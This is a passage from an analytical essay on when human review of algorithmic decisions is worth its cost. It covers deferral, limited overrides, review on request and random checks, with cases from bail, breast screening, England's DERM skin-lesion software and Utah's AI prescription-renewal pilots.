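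The hearing matters most to the 170 people who would be detained under the rule, and the court could hear them after the rule has been applied. For the hearing to mean anything, the court would need the power to release some of them. On the study's estimates, about 35 of the 170 would miss court or be arrested again if released. Even a judge with no skill, who released 30 of them at random, would free about 24 people who would do neither and six who would do at least one. The court would have to hold the hearings quickly, because a few days in jail can make someone lose his job.

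Better-designed review might add two errors per thousand instead of 20 if doctors worked with an AI as they did in Everett and colleagues' trial. A patient's wish to have a doctor explain and take responsibility for her treatment could then easily outweigh those errors. In sentencing, nobody can count the errors without first deciding what the punishment is supposed to achieve.

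## Using human judgment without reviewing every case

A court that holds hearings only for the defendants a rule would detain is partway between full automation and human review of every case. Agencies can also choose from several other arrangements, and can combine them.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert as a source of facts | Rates or observes something, which the rule combines with the other facts | Expert time in every case |
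| Deferral | Decides the cases that the rule is unsure about or that look unlike past ones | Expert time in those cases |
| Limited overrides | Sees every case, but may change only a few outputs or change them only slightly | Expert time in every case |
| Review on request | Decides again when someone affected asks | Expert time for each request |
| Random checks | Decides a sample of cases again, to see whether the rule still works | Expert time in a fixed share of cases |

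### When a case is worth reviewing

A case is worth reviewing if the harm the reviewer can be expected to prevent, less the harm his wrong overrides add, is greater than the cost of the review:

(1 – *a*) × *h* × *c* – *a* × *f* × *d* > *r*

As in the accuracy condition for overrides, *a* is the rule's accuracy, and the reviewer overrides a share *h* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. A right override prevents harm *c*, a wrong one causes harm *d*, and the review costs *r*. These values must be specific to the kind of case in question, not averages over all cases.

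Suppose a benefits office puts the harm of any wrong decision at £2,000, and half an hour of an official's time costs £30. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Routine case | Deferred case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule's accuracy | 98% | 60% |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer corrects | 40% | 60% |
| Right outputs he overrides | 1% | 20% |
| Harm prevented | £16 | £480 |
| Harm added | £19.60 | £240 |
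| Cost of review | £30 | £30 |
| Net result | –£33.60 | +£210 |

If 9,000 of the office's 10,000 cases are routine, reviewing every case would reduce wrong decisions by about 104. That reduction is worth about £208,000, but the reviews would cost £300,000. Reviewing only the 1,000 deferred cases would prevent 120 wrong decisions for £30,000. So reviewing every case can cost more than it is worth, even when reviewers raise accuracy and premise 3 is false.

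A review is worth at most (1 – *a*) × *c*, the harm a perfect reviewer would prevent. For the routine cases this is £40. An agency can calculate this limit without knowing how good its reviewers are. The formula excludes the value of a hearing to the person who gets one, but an agency that values hearings can subtract that amount from the cost of the review.

### Experts as a source of facts

Einhorn's pathologists noticed useful details in their slides but combined them badly. Dawes and colleagues proposed a way of putting rules into use that fits this finding. Instead of letting experts improve on the rule's answer, an agency should use their judgments to improve the rule:

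1. Experts name something they think matters and the rule leaves out. It can be as subjective as how much an interviewer liked the applicant.
2. They record it in the same reliable way for every case.
3. A statistician adds it to the rule and finds out whether it improves the predictions.
4. As outcomes come in, the statistician checks whether each fact still deserves its weight.

A Louisiana board member impressed by a warden's praise could rate each prisoner's progress from 1 to 5. After a few thousand releases, the state would know whether those ratings predicted anything, at least among the people it had released.

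Rules can sometimes come to predict better than an expert who has more information. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which a doctor who had examined the patients predicted the outcome of critical illness better than APACHE-II, an intensive-care score. Other researchers then showed that its successor, APACHE-III, predicted survival to hospital discharge better than such judgments. But the pooled intensive-care studies still favoured physicians, so scores may not yet include everything a doctor observes at the bedside.

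This arrangement saves no expert time, since someone has to rate every case. Raters may also learn to steer the result. An interviewer who wants a man released can give him a 5, which amounts to overriding the rule. The ratings would then predict less well, and the rule would give them less weight if the agency kept updating it.

### Deferring uncertain and unusual cases

Deferral means sending selected cases from the rule to a person. In the simplest version, the agency sets two cut-offs instead of one. The rule decides cases above the higher cut-off or below the lower one, and a person decides those in between. Vara (2026), a company that makes software for breast screening, calls this kind of system "decision referral". The software handles the exams it is very confident about and leaves the harder ones to a radiologist. In the discussion that Wharton Human AI Research summarized, Moehring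 suggested a similar approach for any setting where AI is often highly confident.

A rule can also produce a confident estimate for an unusual case. For example, it may give a 19-year-old with a rare disease a 3% risk of dying even though the records used to build it include nobody like her. The agency therefore needs a separate test for cases that differ from those records.

Deferral helps only if the person does better than the rule on the deferred cases. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow can order another scan. But a parole board may have no further information about a man with a 50% risk of reoffending, because whether he reoffends depends on whom he meets after his release. In that case, half an hour of review would improve the prediction very little.

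The psychology department at Oregon used deferral for admissions after Dawes tested his cut-off there. A formula screened out the weakest applicants, and professors read the other applications. Dawes and colleagues report that Goldberg later published a revised formula, told people below the cut-off not to waste their time applying, and told everyone else the chance of admission at each score. Some people called this dehumanising, but the professors thought it was more honest than taking a $25 fee from applicants who had no chance.

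In medical imaging, software can often decide a large share of cases by itself. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, an evidence review from January 2026, found that AI handled an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays alone and caught 97.8% of the abnormal ones. Radiologists catch 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and what they are looking for, but those figures come from different studies with different patients. The share that AI handled ranged from 15% to 99.8%, mostly because some studies used unusually sick groups. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to use AI on mammograms, found that software cleared 20% to 70% of exams when it was allowed to dismiss the lowest-risk ones.

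AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial of this design in Córdoba, Spain, with 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, radiologists did not read the low-risk exams, which cut their workload by 64%. The strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under the usual reading by two radiologists. The gain must have come from the exams that radiologists read, since the strategy could not find cancers in the exams they skipped. It also called almost 15% more women back for further tests. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) explains that this was a trial, not yet routine practice, and that every exam also had the standard double reading.

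Some screening programmes vary the amount of review instead of dropping it. The Capital Region of Denmark has used AI since November 2021 to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to a similar system or to ordinary double reading. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI supported mammography screening* reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group were found only after the screening. This is a good measure because it counts cancers that both the readers and the software missed.

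### Skin lesions in England

Some English hospitals already let AI decide cases that no specialist sees. Staff photograph a suspicious mole through a magnifying lens on a smartphone, and software called DERM classifies it. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, a patient whose lesion DERM labels benign can leave the urgent cancer pathway with advice to keep watching it. A dermatologist reviews lesions that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. Hospitals can also add a human "second read". In May 2025 NICE, which advises the health service on new treatments and technology, recommended DERM for three years while researchers gather more evidence, according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*.

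Patients with black or brown skin get an extra check by a health professional during this period because skin cancer is rarer in these groups and DERM's performance is less certain, according to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*. This is deferral for unusual data, regardless of how confident DERM is about a particular mole.

Skin Analytics reports that its product DERM caught 97% of 1,889 melanomas between December 2023 and November 2025, missing about 57. Of the 89,790 lesions that DERM cleared of melanoma, 99.9% were free of it. Melanoma is so rare among these patients that clearing everybody would have been right about 98% of the time, so the 99.9% figure is less impressive than it looks. The number of missed melanomas may rise, since some patients could have one that nobody has found yet.

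Whether a second read is worthwhile depends mostly on its price. At an assumed £20 per lesion, reading all 89,790 again would have cost about £1.8 million. If the readers had found all 57 missed melanomas, that would have been about £32,000 for each one, which a health service might well pay. Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a consultancy report for NHS England, estimated that autonomous pathways could save up to £86 per case, partly through fewer biopsies. If dropping the second read saved that much, keeping it would cost about £135,000 for each missed melanoma found. The readers would also raise false alarms. If they sent 5% of the harmless lesions to hospital, about 4,500 people would join the queue for no benefit.

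### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah plans to remove case-by-case review of AI prescription renewals in stages. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI system called Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. It can't write new prescriptions or renew prescriptions for addictive drugs. In the first phase, a doctor has to approve every renewal, and the pilot was still in that phase in August 2026.

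Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's own doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one doctor had approved 97% of the recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought it was too cautious in 31% of those. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, adds that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

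These figures measure agreement, not what happened to patients. The doctors relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss a side effect it had not asked about. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that nobody had notified the office of a serious safety incident, but that the office had no robust evidence of benefit. The first phase is also small, covering 250 patients according to Healthesystems. If none of them came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be 1.2%, because at that rate 250 patients would have about a 5% chance of all avoiding harm.

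The Utah Medical Board (2026) argues that no renewal is routine, because each one requires a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. It warns that patients could otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state can't settle this objection with the agreement figures, because each renewal might look reasonable on the day. It would have to follow patients over time. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the company expects to move to fully automated renewals soon. Accounts of the second phase differ. Healthesystems describes doctors reviewing every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reports that they review a 10% sample. By October, Utah had four pilots of this general kind (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

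### Limits on overrides

An agency that wants to keep some overrides can limit how many its staff make or how large they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people accept a rule more readily when they can override it within such limits. They gave 288 people nine facts about each of 20 real high school students and asked them to predict how each student had ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100. Participants earned more for accurate answers. They could rely on their own predictions or on a statistical model, which they knew was off by an average of 17.5 points.

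Only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change its answers. When they could change any 10 of its 20 answers, 73% chose it, and when they could adjust every answer by up to 10 points, 76% did. In a second experiment with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. Among those who could move the model's answers by up to 10 points, 71% chose it, as did 71% of those limited to 5 points and 68% of those limited to 2. Of those who could not change the answers, 47% chose the model.

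The adjustments did not clearly make the model better. In the first round of a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned the method at random, and people who had to accept the model's answers made significantly smaller errors than people who could change them freely. Those with a 10-point limit did about as well as the unchanged model. In the second round, people chose their own method:

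| Method chosen in the second round | Average error, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 points | 17.9 |
| Model unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own predictions | 24.5 |

Small adjustments are therefore useful because they get people to use the model at all. This matters to a company whose staff can ignore the model, but less to a court that can require its use. Even a court benefits from willing staff, though, and people who had been allowed to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the unchanged model the next time (30% versus 12%). None of the participants were professional forecasters, who might be harder to satisfy.

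Limiting the size of adjustments would stop people from fully correcting predictions in the cases where an override is most useful. If a sociologist could lower the professor's .84 probability by only 10 points, to .74, the sociologist would still predict that a man in a hip cast will go to the cinema. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may help when people know something important that the model doesn't. Limiting the number of adjustments suits such cases better because it allows a few complete corrections.

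The agency could also allow overrides only by people whose past overrides proved right. It would have to choose them by their record, since knowledge of the subject is a poor guide. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed which of the leading candidates had won baseball's Most Valuable Player award. The participants knew that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. The baseball experts did worse than the others, apparently because they picked that player less often, and both groups would have done better by picking him every time.

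Results take a long time to accumulate, though. A reviewer whose overrides are right only half the time, and so do no good, would still get at least 24 out of 40 right by luck about once in seven or eight tries. In a department of 50 such reviewers, six or seven would do that well. Luck would be a very unlikely explanation for 120 right out of 200, but a reviewer who makes two overrides a month would need more than eight years to make that many. Bail judges' past performance did predict their later performance, so judging reviewers by their record is sound where they handle many cases and the outcomes become known.

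### Review on request

People who have been refused something often know facts about their case that the rule leaves out, so review on request is a good way to find broken-leg cases. Deferring only uncertain predictions to a person would miss the professor, because .84 is a fairly confident prediction, but he knows about his hip cast and could ask for a review.

Reviewing cases on request also raises the share of wrong decisions among the cases a reviewer sees. Suppose a rule refuses 1,000 benefit claims, and 100 of those refusals are wrong. If half of the wrongly refused claimants ask for a review, and a tenth of the others do, the office gets 140 requests, of which 50 (36%) concern wrong refusals. A reviewer who checked all 1,000 refusals would have to override wrong ones at more than nine times the rate of right ones to improve accuracy, but a reviewer who checked only the 140 would need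 to do so at just over 1.8 times the rate.

Review on request works only if the people whose cases were decided wrongly ask for it. In the example, 50 wrongly refused claimants never ask, perhaps because they did not understand the letter. Hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their favour, so requests would never reveal the dangerous man whom a rule released. There is much less evidence for this design than for deferral, although British law now relies on it for most automated decisions.

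An agency can combine the two. In another of Utah's pilots, a company called Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce says the AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human.

### Random checks

To learn how often the rule is wrong in the cases it decides alone, the agency has to examine a random sample of them, because neither deferral nor requests can show this. The sample should include both approvals and refusals, and the checker should not see the rule's answer first, since people's judgments tend to shift towards it.

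The sample has to be large enough to reveal the errors it is meant to find. If a rule's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, a sample of 100 will contain about four errors instead of two, which could easily be chance. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 40 instead of 20, which is unlikely to be chance. But even a sample of 1,000 lesions that DERM cleared would probably include no more than one missed melanoma. Errors this rare need a different check, such as comparing a list of all discharged patients with later cancer diagnoses.

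Dawes and colleagues also describe a statistical test for drift. An analyst who suspects that something changed on a certain date adds a variable to the rule, set at 0 for cases before that date and 1 for cases after it. The analyst then allows the weights of the other facts to differ between the two periods. Suppose that finishing a prison course was associated with a 10-point lower risk of reoffending before the state began giving credit for courses, and a 2-point lower risk afterwards. The test would show whether chance could explain the difference. If it couldn't, the analyst would reduce the rule's weight for courses.

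### Confident mistakes and lost skill

Deferring uncertain cases to a person works only when the rule's mistakes fall among those cases, and often they don't. If Allegheny County had deferred only borderline scores, many families with faulty low scores would have received no human review. The call workers caught some of these errors because they looked at every case, so an agency that stops reviewing every case will miss some errors that it now catches. It may miss fewer than it expects, since participants in the heart-sound experiment often accepted wrong answers. Random checks would catch the more common mistakes among cases that aren't deferred.

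The other weakness is that people who decide few cases may get worse at deciding them. Deferral reduces the practice that skilled intuition needs and changes the mix of cases people see. A dermatologist who receives only the lesions that DERM has flagged sees more cancers per hour but far fewer harmless moles, and might start to find everything suspicious. New doctors could be worse off, because they would never have learned what ordinary cases look like.

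Prasanna Tambe, who hosted the Wharton discussion, suggested taking the AI away from time to time to keep people's skills sharp. An agency could do this by giving staff a random sample of routine cases without the rule's answer and telling them afterwards how they did. It could use the same cases to check for drift. The benefits office in the example could have officials decide 450 of its 9,000 routine cases this way for £13,500 a year. Their wrong answers would do no harm as long as the rule's decision stood unless a second official confirmed it was mistaken.
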